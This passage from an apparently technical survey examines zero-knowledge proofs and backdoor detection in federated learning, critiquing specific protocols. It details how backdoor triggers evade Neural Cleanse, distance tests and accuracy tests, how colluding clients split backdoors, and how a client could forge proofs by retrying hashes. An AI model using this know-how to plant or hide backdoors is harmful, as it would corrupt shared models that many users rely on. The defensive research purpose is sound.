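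Checking random positions keeps the proof small. If a share s of the weights is out of range, q checks find at least one with probability of about 1 − (1 − s)^q. For s = 30%, 15 checks give a 99.5% chance. Ghodsi and colleagues argue that attackers want to alter many weights to do more damage. That makes sense for the attacks they tested, which flipped signs, scaled updates or added noise to ruin the model's accuracy. They did not test backdoors, which may need far fewer altered weights. If 60 out of 60,000 weights are out of range, 15 checks find one with probability of about 1.5%, and reaching 99.5% takes about 5,100 checks.

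A server with its own clean data can avoid the medians. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data and publishes it. Each client then proves that its model is close to the reference in direction and distance. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy federated learning is meant to guarantee. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) checks similarity using a fixed public set of examples and requires the update's length to lie between two limits. The lower limit stops clients from collecting rewards for updates that change almost nothing.

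Distance tests found backdoors unreliably in Dao and colleagues' comparison of six detectors on one image dataset. The best detector, a variant of Krum, caught 82–85% of malicious updates, but the server had to know how many each round contained. It removed exactly that many updates, so it removed one honest update for each malicious one it missed. A simple fixed trigger still worked on 12.2% of images, and the strongest optimised trigger worked on 100%. Another detector caught nearly all malicious updates in most attacks, but fewer than one in seven of the updates it flagged were malicious. The other four caught between 1% and 38%.

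Some defences change how the server combines updates instead of rejecting any. *Zero-Knowledge with Robust Learning* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2024) pairs zero-knowledge proofs with a robust learning rate, which reverses the step for a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. When Dao and colleagues tested this rule on a handwriting task, a fixed trigger worked 0.2% of the time, but an optimised trigger worked 73.9% of the time.

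### Accuracy on held-out data

The server could instead ask for a proof that the model labels enough examples correctly:

(number of correct answers) / N ≥ τ.

A client can run this test alone, and the circuit only needs to run the model N times and count. The test catches attackers who wreck the model, but it gives very little evidence about backdoors, as the striped cars example shows.

Suppose triggered inputs make up one in a million of all inputs and the test uses 10,000 examples. The chance that at least one of them has the trigger is

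1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If a test set of 10,000 examples includes one triggered input, the wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, random variation between samples of this size is about 0.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If about one input in a million contains the trigger, a 95% chance of including even one would require about three million examples. The attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, which no amount of ordinary data would reveal.

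The test therefore misses nearly every competently made backdoor. Its false alarms would mainly affect honest clients whose data differ from the test set, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 that is still a standard baseline, looks for the trigger itself. It represents a trigger as a pattern p and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Stamping an image x gives

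x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

For each label t, the method takes clean images and uses gradient descent to find the m and p that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + c‖m‖₁.

The first term is small when the model f assigns stamped images to t. The second, weighted by a constant c, is small when the mask covers little of the image. For most labels, the mask has to cover a large part of the image before f assigns the image to that label. If an attacker has planted a small patch as a trigger for one label, a small mask is enough.

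The method then looks for a label with an unusually small mask. Suppose the mask sizes for five labels are 47, 49, 50, 52 and 12. Their median is 49. The distances from it are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 37, and the median distance is 2. The anomaly index divides a label's distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, so the last label scores 37/2.97, or about 12.5, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

In recent tests, Neural Cleanse did poorly on triggers other than small, reliable patches. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that it clearly identified the target label when the backdoor worked nearly always, but could not tell models with deliberately weaker backdoors from clean ones. It also missed the trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), a faint pattern spread over the whole image, with anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12 on two datasets. Neural Cleanse rewards small masks, which biases it against finding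 such patterns. A newer detector that searches for faint triggers also missed the *Checkerboard* trigger.

Neural Cleanse also works poorly on some newer architectures. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested it on image models adapted from CLIP, which links pictures to text. It found triggers with success rates above 99% whether or not the model had a backdoor. On a vision transformer in *DF-LoGiT* (2026), a version of Neural Cleanse restricted to small masks gave its highest score, 3.05, to "pencil sharpener", which was not the attacker's label. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists several successors that search the model's internal features instead of the image's pixels, which helps with triggers that blend into the image or warp it.

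Trigger reconstruction has a better record than these cases suggest. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-year US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They judge trigger reconstruction to be arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Like Pham and Sun, they also found that clean models pick up exploitable shortcuts from their training data, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs.

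### Proving that a search failed

A trigger is easy to check once someone has found it, but an honest client must prove that it searched for one and found nothing. A search that stops after zero steps also finds nothing, so the proof is useful only if it shows that the client ran the whole search.

The circuit must therefore contain every step for every label. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses up to 300 steps per label, or 3,000 for ten labels. If each step uses 32 images, and computing a gradient takes about three times as much computation as running the model, the search is equivalent to 288,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for the accuracy test above. The circuit must also handle the exponentials, logarithms, divisions and square roots in the loss and the optimisation method, which are awkward to compute in a finite field.

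The starting point also matters, because gradient descent can end in different places depending on where it begins. Suppose the search misses a particular backdoor from 5% of starting points. A client that chooses its own starting point will find one of these after about 20 attempts, and can then give a valid proof that the search found no backdoor.

The client should commit to its weights before the server sends a random number, and the circuit should derive all the starting masks and patterns, and the order of the images, from that number. If the starting point came from a hash of the commitment instead, the client could commit to the same weights repeatedly, changing the randomness r and therefore the hash each time, until it found a starting point from which the search fails. The client also must not choose the images, since it could pick ones on which the search does badly.

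With all this in place, an accepted proof shows that one prescribed search, from a random start, found no suspicious trigger. The proof's value depends on how often that search misses real backdoors. Researchers would need to measure this miss rate on the version of the search in the circuit, since rounding numbers to fit a finite field can lead a long optimisation to a different result. The federated designs above all prove something simpler, which is unsurprising given how much computation this proof takes and how easily rounding can change the search's result.

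### Inspecting weights and activations

A backdoor has to be stored in the weights, so a test might detect it without running any triggered input. The simplest version computes some features z of the weights and accepts the model if a weighted sum a · z is below a threshold. The circuit for this is small if the features are simple sums and products. Choosing a and the threshold is difficult because it usually requires a collection of clean models, and often backdoored ones too.

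Such a collection may not represent the clients. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model. Its original false alarm rate came only from models trained with one recipe. The test flagged two of six clean models when the learning rate was cut to a quarter. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. This is encouraging, but zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Federated clients differ in both data and settings, so their false alarm rate could easily be higher than in the laboratory.

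Dahlem and Vieira rebuilt a detector that uses the spectrum of the weight matrices. It rated a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one 96% of the time for obvious backdoors and 65% of the time for backdoors designed for stealth. Guessing would give 50%. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis fast and effective on smaller models with good reference sets, but much less so on large ones.

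Other tests in this family use activations, the values that units inside the network take when it processes an input. They need clean examples and at least one run of the model on each, so proving them takes about as much computation as proving an accuracy test. The two most fully developed protocols for backdoors are Nguyen and Thai's, which uses a pruning test, and *ZORRO* (2025), which uses a frequency test on the weights.

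### Attackers who know the test

Because the test is public, attackers can train their models to pass it or choose a kind of backdoor that it detects poorly. Examples include the weakened backdoors that escaped Neural Cleanse and the stealthy ones that escaped the spectral detector. Few published miss rates come from experiments in which the attackers knew the test.

Norm limits are an exception. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, they held up against such attackers on common inputs but not on rare ones. An attacker can turn common inputs into rare ones by adding an artificial pattern of pixels. Adding such a pattern with a limit in force raised the backdoor's accuracy by more than 85% in their digit task and 25% in their image task.

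Some attacks cannot at first be detected by testing the attackers' updates, because they exploit weaknesses that the shared model picked up from honest training. Dao and colleagues studied attackers who optimise the trigger against the current shared model. On one image dataset, such triggers worked on up to 60% of test images before any malicious client had trained on them.

### Backdoors divided among clients

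An attacker who controls several clients can also split a backdoor update among them. Suppose the backdoor requires adding (15, 20) to the sum of the updates. This vector has length 25, so one client could not send it under a limit of 5. But five clients can each send (3, 4), which has length exactly 5. All five can truthfully prove that they obeyed the limit, and secure aggregation adds their vectors to get (15, 20).

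Lycklama and colleagues tested this by dividing a scaled update among the malicious clients in each round. In the digit task, the backdoor almost never worked when two of the 30 clients were malicious, but its success rate exceeded 50% with eight. In the image task, the success rate was low with two malicious clients out of 40 and exceeded 50% with 20. An attacker would struggle to control such a share of every round in a deployment with hundreds of thousands of phones, but could more plausibly do so among ten hospitals.

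The attacker can instead divide the trigger, so that each malicious client trains on one piece of a pattern and the attacker later shows the model the whole pattern. Dao and colleagues found this weaker than earlier work had claimed. When the server selected clients at random, the divided trigger worked on 37.8% of images in one task, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary trigger with the same number of pixels. In another task, the divided trigger worked on almost no images. It became stronger when all the malicious clients took part in the same rounds, as the original experiments had assumed.

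Distance tests can also fail against groups of malicious clients, whose updates can make one another look normal. When several clients sent scaled updates in the same round, the updates were closer to each other than to the honest ones, and Krum tended to select them. The backdoor then worked on 75.8% of triggered images in the image task.

A proof about one client's update cannot rule out a backdoor that exists only in the sum. But the server knows the sum and the new shared model, so it can run Neural Cleanse or any other test on that model before sending it out. This requires no zero-knowledge proof, and no client loses any privacy. If the model fails, the server can discard the round, but it will not know which clients were responsible.

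## Tying the proof to the submitted model and to fair test data

With secure aggregation, a client sends the server a proof about committed weights and, separately, a masked or encrypted update that is added to the sum. Only the update changes the shared model. If nothing ties the update to the committed weights, an attacker can train one clean model and one backdoored model, prove that the clean one passed the test, and submit the backdoored one, and the proof will still be valid.

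### Hashing the weights or sharing a commitment

One remedy is to hash the weights inside the circuit. The hash becomes part of the public statement, and anyone who later receives the weights can hash them and compare. Dahlem and Vieira do this for add-ons to language models. Their circuit uses Poseidon, a hash function made of field additions and multiplications, which take little computation to prove. The publisher mixes a secret random number into the hash so that others can't test a guess at the weights by hashing it. The machine that runs the model then loads the add-on only if its weights match the hash. Proving took 6.4 seconds without the hash and up to 48 seconds with it.

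This works less well with secure aggregation. The server never receives a client's weights, so it cannot hash them, and it cannot add the clients' hashes to get the hash of their summed weights. Each client would have to prove that its masked message contains the hashed weights, so the circuit would need to include the masking as well. Lycklama and colleagues consider this impractical for masks that cancel in pairs because of the computation required. The circuit would have to repeat the key agreements and the long pseudorandom calculations behind each mask.

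The other remedy is to use the same commitment for the proof and the aggregation. The client proves that the committed weights passed the test, and the server checks the sum it receives against the commitments. Pedersen commitments make this possible because multiplying them gives a commitment to the sum of their contents.

### Checking the sum against the commitments

The toy group from the first section can illustrate the check. It uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, and exponents wrap around at 11. Client A has the update 2 and the randomness 5, so its commitment is 6. Client B has the update 4 and the randomness 3, so its commitment is 18. The server learns that the updates sum to 6 and the randomness to 8. As in the first section, the product of the two clients' commitments leaves a remainder of 16. A commitment to the two sums is also 16, so the server accepts.

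Suppose B commits to 4 and proves that 4 passes the test, but submits 7. The updates then sum to 9, and 2⁹ · 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 13, so the server rejects the sum.

B could still do this undetected by reporting its randomness as 4 instead of 3, because 2⁹ · 3⁹ leaves a remainder of 16. In a real group, the binding property prevents B from finding such a number.

B can also use wrapping around to cheat. If B submits 15 instead of 4, the sum is 17, and 2¹⁷ equals 2⁶ because the exponents differ by 11. The server must therefore reject any sum that honest clients could not have produced, and each client must prove that its committed weights lie in the permitted range. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* limits all values so that no calculation reaches half the group's order, which ensures that two numbers that agree after wrapping around are equal as ordinary integers.

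The check covers only the sum. If A and B are both malicious, they can commit to 2 and 4 but submit 5 and 1, and the server will not detect it. This is harmless, since the shared model changes exactly as it would have if they had submitted 2 and 4.

### Why the server should not collect each client's randomness

To run this check, the server needs the sum of all the clients' randomness. In Nguyen and Thai's version, the server collects each client's randomness and adds it up, which removes the protection the randomness was meant to provide.

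Client B's commitment is 18 and its randomness is 3. The server computes 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. It then divides the commitment by 4, again modulo 23, and gets 16, because 4 · 16 = 64 leaves a remainder of 18. So gˣ = 16, where x is B's update. The server computes powers of 2 starting from 2⁰, gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and concludes that x = 4.

A rounded weight x can be found from gˣ by searching its few possible values, even though nobody knows an efficient way to find an arbitrary x in a realistic group. A weight rounded to 8 bits has 256 possible values. Nguyen and Thai assume that each entry of the summed update fits into three bytes, so a single client's entry has at most about 16.8 million possible values. If every weight has its own commitment, anyone can look them all up in one table of the powers of g, which takes up about half a gigabyte with 32-byte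 group elements. Lycklama and colleagues use the same kind of search legitimately. Their server obtains g raised to the sum of the clients' weights, and can find the sum because it is small.

If one commitment covers the whole vector, the server can't search for one weight at a time, and even ten 8-bit weights have 2⁸⁰ combinations. But it can still test a guess of the whole vector. For example, if it suspects that a client trained on one of 1,000 possible datasets, using a procedure with no random choices, it can train on each dataset and check which resulting update matches the commitment.

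Nguyen and Thai offer a proof that the server learns only the sum of the updates. The component they analyse receives the clients' proofs and commitments, the encrypted sum and the decryption key. It does not receive the individual randomness, which appears only in their detailed description of the check.

The check uses only the total, so each client can append its randomness to its update before encrypting it. The server then learns the totals 6 and 8 but neither 5 nor 3. If the server colludes with A, it can subtract A's 5 from 8 to recover B's randomness. But it could also recover B's update by subtracting A's update from the sum, so the randomness gives it nothing new.

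Other designs already follow this rule. Lycklama and colleagues use the secure aggregation masks as the commitment randomness, and the server recovers only the sum of the masks. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) splits the work between two servers. One receives the encrypted updates. The other receives the keys and passes on only their sum, because a client's key would expose that client's update.

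### Tying each ciphertext to its commitment

A failed additive check shows the server that somebody cheated but not who. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by having each client prove that its encrypted update contains the committed one.

In a toy version of their encryption, a client with update x picks a secret key s and a small error e, and sends 7s + e + 10x. Client A has x = 2, s = 5 and e = 1, and sends 56. Client B has x = 4, s = 3 and e = 1, and sends 62. The server adds these to get 118 and learns from a group of helper clients that the keys sum to 8. It subtracts 7 · 8 = 56, rounds the remaining 62 to 60, and divides by 10 to get 6, the correct sum.

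The helpers hold pieces of each key, so B could encrypt honestly and then give them pieces of the wrong key. If B hands out pieces of 13 instead of 3, the helpers report a total of 18. The server then computes 118 − 126 = −8, rounds it to −10, and gets a sum of −1. Each client must therefore also prove that the pieces it handed out belong to the key in its ciphertext. For an update of about 16,000 numbers, the proofs that link the ciphertext, the key and the commitment took about seven seconds, nearly half of the client's total proving time.

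Treating the ciphertext itself as the commitment would be simpler, because the client would not need to make a separate one. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) does this with an existing set of proofs called LZKSA. But Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou found that LZKSA provides neither soundness nor zero knowledge. Reusing the ciphertext may still be a good idea, but it needs different proofs.

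### Who chooses the test data

A proof tied to the submitted model can still rely on unfair test data. Tests that use only the weights, such as norm limits and the frequency test in *ZORRO*, avoid this problem. Nguyen and Thai's test needs validation images, but their protocol does not specify who supplies them.

The easiest choice of test data is a public dataset, fixed in advance. It puts nobody's private data at risk, and the server can't use it to probe a particular client. But the client can fit its model to the examples. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that scored over 99% on a known audit dataset and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. They forged the training data and then trained normally, so a proof that the client followed the prescribed training procedure would not have exposed the attack.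 Simple statistical comparisons between the training and audit data did not expose it either. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

Their experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy tests, but not backdoor tests. The same weakness very likely applies to any backdoor test that runs the model on known examples, since an attacker can train the model to behave normally on those examples.

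If the client tests the model on its own data, the data can stay in the witness, which is ideal for privacy. This may also reduce false alarms, because a model from a hospital that treats a rare disease is tested on patients like the hospital's own. But it badly weakens soundness, because the client can keep drawing samples until a backdoored model passes, or invent the examples. Requiring the client to commit to the data before training prevents it from choosing samples later, but not from inventing them. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted auditor to vouch for the authenticity of clients' data. This could help here, although the server would then rely on the auditor as well as on the proof.

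A third party's word is unnecessary if the server draws the examples itself and reveals them after the client has committed to its weights. Luck and colleagues recommend this order, because the examples are then independent of the model. For N independent examples, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a model with true accuracy a scores τ or more:

Pr[score ≥ τ] ≤ e^(−2N(τ − a)²), for τ > a.

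A model with a true accuracy of 90% therefore has at most a 0.7% chance of scoring 95% on 1,000 fresh examples. This makes the score a reliable measure of accuracy on ordinary data, but it doesn't make accuracy a better test for backdoors.

A client that commits early and receives the examples can pass them to one that hasn't committed yet, so the server should wait for every commitment or give each client different examples. It also can't reuse examples that clients have seen. At 1,000 examples per round, 500 rounds require 500,000 examples, which a server that lacks clean data will struggle to supply.

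If the server chooses the test examples, it can also include a guess at a client's private message, as discussed earlier. To limit this, the server can commit in advance to a large pool of examples, from which the test sample is drawn at random. The server commits to a random number, the client commits to its weights and sends its own random number, and the sum of the two determines the sample. If the pool has 500,000 examples and the test uses 1,000, a particular guess has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a given test. This doesn't help if the server fills the whole pool with guesses, so someone else would have to inspect the pool.

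Finally, the server can keep its examples secret even during the test, which makes it much harder for the client to fit its model to them. The server can also reuse the examples, although each pass or fail answer still reveals a little about them. Neither side can run the test alone, because the client has the weights and the server has the examples. They need a joint computation on hidden inputs, with a proof that the client entered its committed weights. This takes a lot of computation. Even comparing two hidden numbers takes a relatively large amount, as *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* points out, because the computation must take the same steps whatever the numbers are. The client must also trust the server not to test the model on a guess at the client's private data, because it can't see which examples the server uses.

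### Fresh challenges and replayed proofs

The random choices inside a proof must also come after the commitment. Suppose the client claims that a hidden vector is zero, and the server checks this by taking its dot product with a random vector. If the client knows in advance that the random vector will be (1, 2), it can commit to (2, −1) and pass, since 2 − 2 = 0. If the server picks (3, 5) after the client commits, the result is 6 − 5 = 1, and the client fails.

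Dahlem and Vieira's proof uses ten random vectors, derived by hashing the commitment and the rest of the public statement. A false claim passes with probability about 2⁻¹³⁰ per attempt.

A client can reuse an old proof, even an honestly generated one, to get an untested model accepted. Suppose the shared model is a single weight of 10, and a client submits the difference 3 after proving that 13 passes the test. Several rounds later the shared weight is 14, and the client resends the same commitment, proof and difference. The additive check succeeds, but the resulting model is 17, which nobody has tested. The round-dependent challenge described earlier makes the old proof fail. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, clients also sign their submissions together with the session and round number, which stops them from combining pieces from different rounds.

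A client might also copy another client's submission, which in Ma and colleagues' protocol could expose that client's update. A helper that receives a bad piece of a key complains to the server and reveals the decrypted piece as evidence. A malicious client working with the server could submit an honest client's encrypted pieces as its own, provoke complaints, and read the decrypted pieces in the evidence. To prevent this, each encrypted piece carries a label naming the round, the sender and the helper, so a copy submitted under another name is invalid and a complaint about it reveals nothing.

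Each client should get only one submission per round. Otherwise, a client could commit to ten backdoored models, wait for the test data, and continue with whichever one passes. Ordinary signatures make repeat submissions easy to spot but show who took part. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests a type of group signature that reveals when the same member signs twice in one round, but hides the member's identity and doesn't link their signatures across rounds.

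### Clients that drop out

The additive check works only if the product of the commitments covers exactly the clients whose updates are in the sum. In Nguyen and Thai's scheme, any sufficiently large group of clients can decrypt the sum, so a client that uploads its update and then goes offline is still included. But if it goes offline before sending its randomness, the server can't complete the check. Putting the randomness inside the encrypted update solves this problem too, because the same decryption then yields the totals of both the updates and the randomness.

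A curious server can exploit dropouts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 3, 4 and 5. If the server obtains the sum of all three, 12, then claims that C dropped out and obtains the sum of the other two, 7, it learns that C's update is 5. Everyone who helps with decryption must therefore agree on one list of clients. Ma and colleagues' helpers also stop if the list is too short, since a sum over few clients reveals more about each of them. With allowances of 5% for dropouts and 5% for malicious clients, they would require at least 900 names out of 1,000. If a round fails and the server restarts it, the new attempt gets a new identifier so that nobody can mix messages from the two attempts.

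### When a proof fails

If an honest client's model fails the test and the client sends no proof, the server can't tell whether the client failed the test or lost its connection. An invalid proof is more suspicious, because it comes from either an attacker or a software fault. Lycklama and colleagues discard an update with an invalid proof and flag the client as corrupt. Treating a missing proof the same way would punish honest clients with unusual data.

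The server should remove rejected clients before it decrypts the sum. If it decrypts a sum of 12, finds that C's proof is invalid, and then computes the sum without C as 7, it learns that C's update was 5. This matters if C is honest and its software made a mistake. To save time, Lycklama and colleagues suggest checking the proofs while clients train for the next round. If a proof fails, the server cancels the new round and restores the earlier model. This avoids computing the smaller sum but loses the work of both rounds.

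A failed check on the sum is harder to handle because it doesn't identify the cheater. Lycklama and colleagues abandon the round and start again with other clients. If 1% of clients are malicious and each round has 100 randomly chosen clients, about 63% of rounds contain at least one who could force a restart. Nguyen and Thai face a similar problem with malformed ciphertexts, which make the sum impossible to decrypt. They suggest leaving out different ciphertexts until decryption works. With two bad ciphertexts among 100, the server might have to try 4,950 pairs. Proving separately that each ciphertext is correct avoids this search.

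When the server expels a client, the other clients may want evidence. A non-interactive proof provides it, but the proofs in *ZORRO* are interactive, so everyone else has to trust the verifier's claim that a proof failed. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also have the parties sign their messages before aggregation begins, so that the honest parties can identify whoever made the protocol stop.

Attackers can use published rejections to learn how close to the limit they can go. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* hides which clients were rejected and how many, even from the clients themselves. It can do this because its server has access to the updates and runs the test, but a client that runs a public test on its own model already knows the result.

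## Worked protocol: a pruning test in federated learning (2022)

The previous section covered how Nguyen and Thai's server checks the sum of the updates against the clients' commitments. The rest of their protocol consists of a backdoor test and a proof that the committed weights passed it. Both have flaws, but only those in the proof are fairly easy to repair.

### From a repair to a test

The test comes from a method for removing backdoors described in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). The method relies on the observation that a backdoor often uses neurons (a network's units) that stay at zero on ordinary inputs. A defender can run the model on clean data, record each neuron's average activation, and delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. This may remove the backdoor's neurons before the ones the model needs.

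This worked fairly well on three backdoors from earlier research. Liu and colleagues deleted neurons from one late layer until accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. Because the method is a repair, it can be used without determining whether a model had a backdoor.

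Nguyen and Thai turn it into a test by deleting a single neuron:

1. Run the model on a set of validation images, and record its accuracy and each neuron's average activation.
2. Find the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Delete it by setting its weights and bias to zero.
4. Run the model on the same images again.
5. Pass the model if its accuracy has dropped by a threshold τ.

If τ is 4 percentage points, a model with 93% accuracy passes when deleting its least active neuron lowers accuracy to 88%, and fails when accuracy stays at 93%.

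The test passes a model if pruning lowers its accuracy. The reasoning is that backdoor neurons are the least active ones, so if removing even the least active neuron lowers accuracy on ordinary images, no backdoor neurons can be left. The published description of the algorithm's output reverses this and labels models whose accuracy drops as backdoored. This is presumably a slip, since the rest of the protocol treats those models as clean, but anyone who implemented that line literally would accept the models that the test should reject.

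### Three imaginary parties

To prove that it ran the test, the client uses a technique that Ishai, Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Sahai introduced in 2007. Hazay, Venkitasubramaniam and Weiss write in *Beyond MPC-in-the-Head* that it has since changed how cryptographers design efficient proof systems. The technique borrows from multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Here the client simulates all the parties on its own machine and then shows the server some of their records.

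One repetition of the proof works like this:

1. The client splits its weights into three random vectors that add up to the weights.
2. It simulates a computation in which three parties start with one vector each and jointly run the test. The output is the client's public commitment if the model passes and an error symbol if it fails.
3. It commits to each party's record, which contains the party's starting vector and every message it received.
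4. It hashes these three commitments to select two of the parties.
5. It opens those two parties' records.

The server checks that the records match their commitments, that the hash selects these two parties, and that both records lead to the correct output. It also checks that the messages each party received from the other are the ones the other would have sent.

As printed, the algorithm splits only the weights. The client also has to split the randomness in its public commitment, because the simulated parties use that randomness to compute the output. A server that learned it could search for the weights, as the previous section showed.

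*ZKBoo* (Giacomelli, Madsen and Orlandi, 2016) presents a version of the technique simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the parties need to multiply a secret weight of 3 by a secret activation of 2, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 10.

| | Share of the weight | Share of the activation | Share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Party 2 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Party 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
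| Sum, wrapped at 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Each party's share of the product depends on its own numbers and those of the next party, with party 1 following party 3. For party 1, the calculation is

4 · 5 + 8 · 5 + 4 · 9 = 96, which wraps to 6.

Together, the three parties multiply every share of the weight by every share of the activation exactly once, so their results add up to the product. The full scheme also adds random masks that cancel in the sum, so the shares of the product reveal nothing extra. If the server sees that parties 1 and 2 hold weight shares 4 and 8, it learns nothing about the weight, because party 3's share could be anything from 0 to 9.

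Now suppose the client wants the product to be 9, so it changes party 3's share of the product from 5 to 8. If the server sees the records of parties 1 and 2, it can recompute only party 1's share, which is correct. If it sees the records of parties 2 and 3, it can recompute only party 2's share, which is also correct. It catches the client only if it sees the records of parties 3 and 1, so the change goes undetected two times out of three.

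### The soundness error and the running time

The same reasoning applies to the whole test. If a model fails, an honest simulation produces the error symbol and the server rejects the proof. To avoid this, the client has to falsify something, which leaves at least one pair of records that contradict each other. There are three pairs and the server sees one at random, so it notices the contradiction with probability at least 1/3. A cheating client survives one repetition with probability at most 2/3, and survives λ independent repetitions with probability at most

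(2/3)^λ.

Nguyen and Thai timed the proof on a laptop processor, using a three-layer network that reads handwritten MNIST digits with 93.4% accuracy. A client needed just over five minutes to reach a soundness error of 0.06 and about seven minutes to reach 0.03. At 0.03, the server took about 3.5 minutes to check the proofs of 100 clients.

The formula gives an error of 0.059 for seven repetitions and 0.026 for nine, so each repetition took the client roughly 45 seconds. Time grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, so it is easy to estimate the time needed for a more useful soundness error. Only the top row of this table comes from measurements.

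| Soundness error | Repetitions | Client's time | Server's time for 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9 | 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 69 | about 50 minutes | about 27 minutes |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 137 | about 1 hour 45 minutes | about 55 minutes |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 219 | nearly 3 hours | about 85 minutes |

A client would have to spend this time in every round it joins, for a network that is tiny by current standards.

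The length of the proof may be an even bigger problem. In Nguyen and Thai's analysis, it grows with the number of weights and repetitions. But the records also contain messages about every validation image, so it must grow with the number of images too. Their benchmark builds on *SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019), a three-party protocol for neural networks. In that protocol, running a three-layer network of the same accuracy on 128 digits produced 29 MB of messages. If the validation set is MNIST's 10,000 test images, two runs over it produce about 4.5 GB. Even if only half of this is in the two records the server receives, a proof with 69 repetitions would be more than 150 GB. Newer proof systems, which a later section covers, avoid most of this overhead.

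### Retrying one repetition at a time

The formula (2/3)^λ assumes that the client cannot influence which records it has to open. This is true if the server picks them at random after receiving the commitments. In the non-interactive version, the client computes the choice itself with a hash. As printed, the hash for each repetition covers only that repetition's commitments.

This lets a cheating client work through the repetitions one by one. It falsifies a repetition and computes the hash. If the hash selects the contradictory pair, the client commits to the same three records again with fresh randomness, which gives a new hash. It keeps the repetition once the hash selects a harmless pair, which takes 1.5 tries on average. A false proof therefore takes about 104 tries with 69 repetitions and about 329 with 219. Each try requires only a new commitment and a hash, since the simulated computation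 stays the same. The client can produce a false proof in practically the same time as an honest one, and the server will always accept it.

Giacomelli and colleagues avoid this by computing a single hash over the public statement and the commitments from all repetitions. That hash determines every choice, so changing one commitment redraws all the choices. A cheating client then needs all 69 choices to be favourable at the same time, which takes about (3/2)⁶⁹, or 1.4 trillion, tries. At a billion hashes per second, this would still take only about 24 minutes, so Giacomelli and colleagues consider a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ insufficient for non-interactive proofs. Using 219 repetitions makes the attack infeasible.

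The repair adds almost no overhead, so the retry problem is not a reason to abandon the protocol. However, the repair does not make the benchmark's settings secure, because with nine repetitions and a single hash, a cheating client would need only about 38 tries.

Nguyen and Thai also make a smaller mistake in selecting the two parties. They use a separate hash for each, so both hashes can select the same party. If each hash is equally likely to select any of the three, this happens a third of the time, and the server then has no pair of records to compare. A client with one contradictory pair is therefore caught with probability 2/3 · 1/3 = 2/9 instead of 1/3. Its chance of escaping detection in nine repetitions rises from about 3% to about 10%, and reducing it to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 111 repetitions instead of 69. Using one hash to choose among the three possible pairs fixes this.

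### What two records reveal

The proof is zero knowledge only if the records of any two parties together reveal nothing about the weights. Nguyen and Thai's theorem assumes a three-party computation with this property, but SecureNN lacks it. Wagh and colleagues designed SecureNN to protect secrets from any one of three servers, assuming that the servers do not collude. They note that protecting against two colluding servers would require much heavier cryptography.

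In SecureNN, two of the parties hold the data and the third assists them. Anyone who sees the records of any two parties can recover a secret weight. Suppose the weight is 3 and arithmetic again wraps around at 10. The two data holders have shares of 8 and 5, which add up to 3. To prepare for a multiplication, the assistant picks a random mask, say 6. The data holders then jointly compute the weight minus the mask, which is −3 and wraps to 7, and both see this number. Anyone who sees the assistant's record and that of either data holder can therefore add 6 and 7 to get 3.

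If the benchmark kept these roles, each proof would reveal to the server the weights that secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Nguyen and Thai say only that their implementation is based on SecureNN, so they may have changed this part. Their theorem is unaffected either way, but the timings may not apply to a version that keeps the weights private.

One solution is to use the multiplication method from ZKBoo, which does hide secrets from any two parties. Between real computers, this method would need computationally intensive cryptography to let one party use another's numbers without seeing them. But here the parties are imaginary, and the client that simulates them already has all their numbers, so it can do the arithmetic directly.

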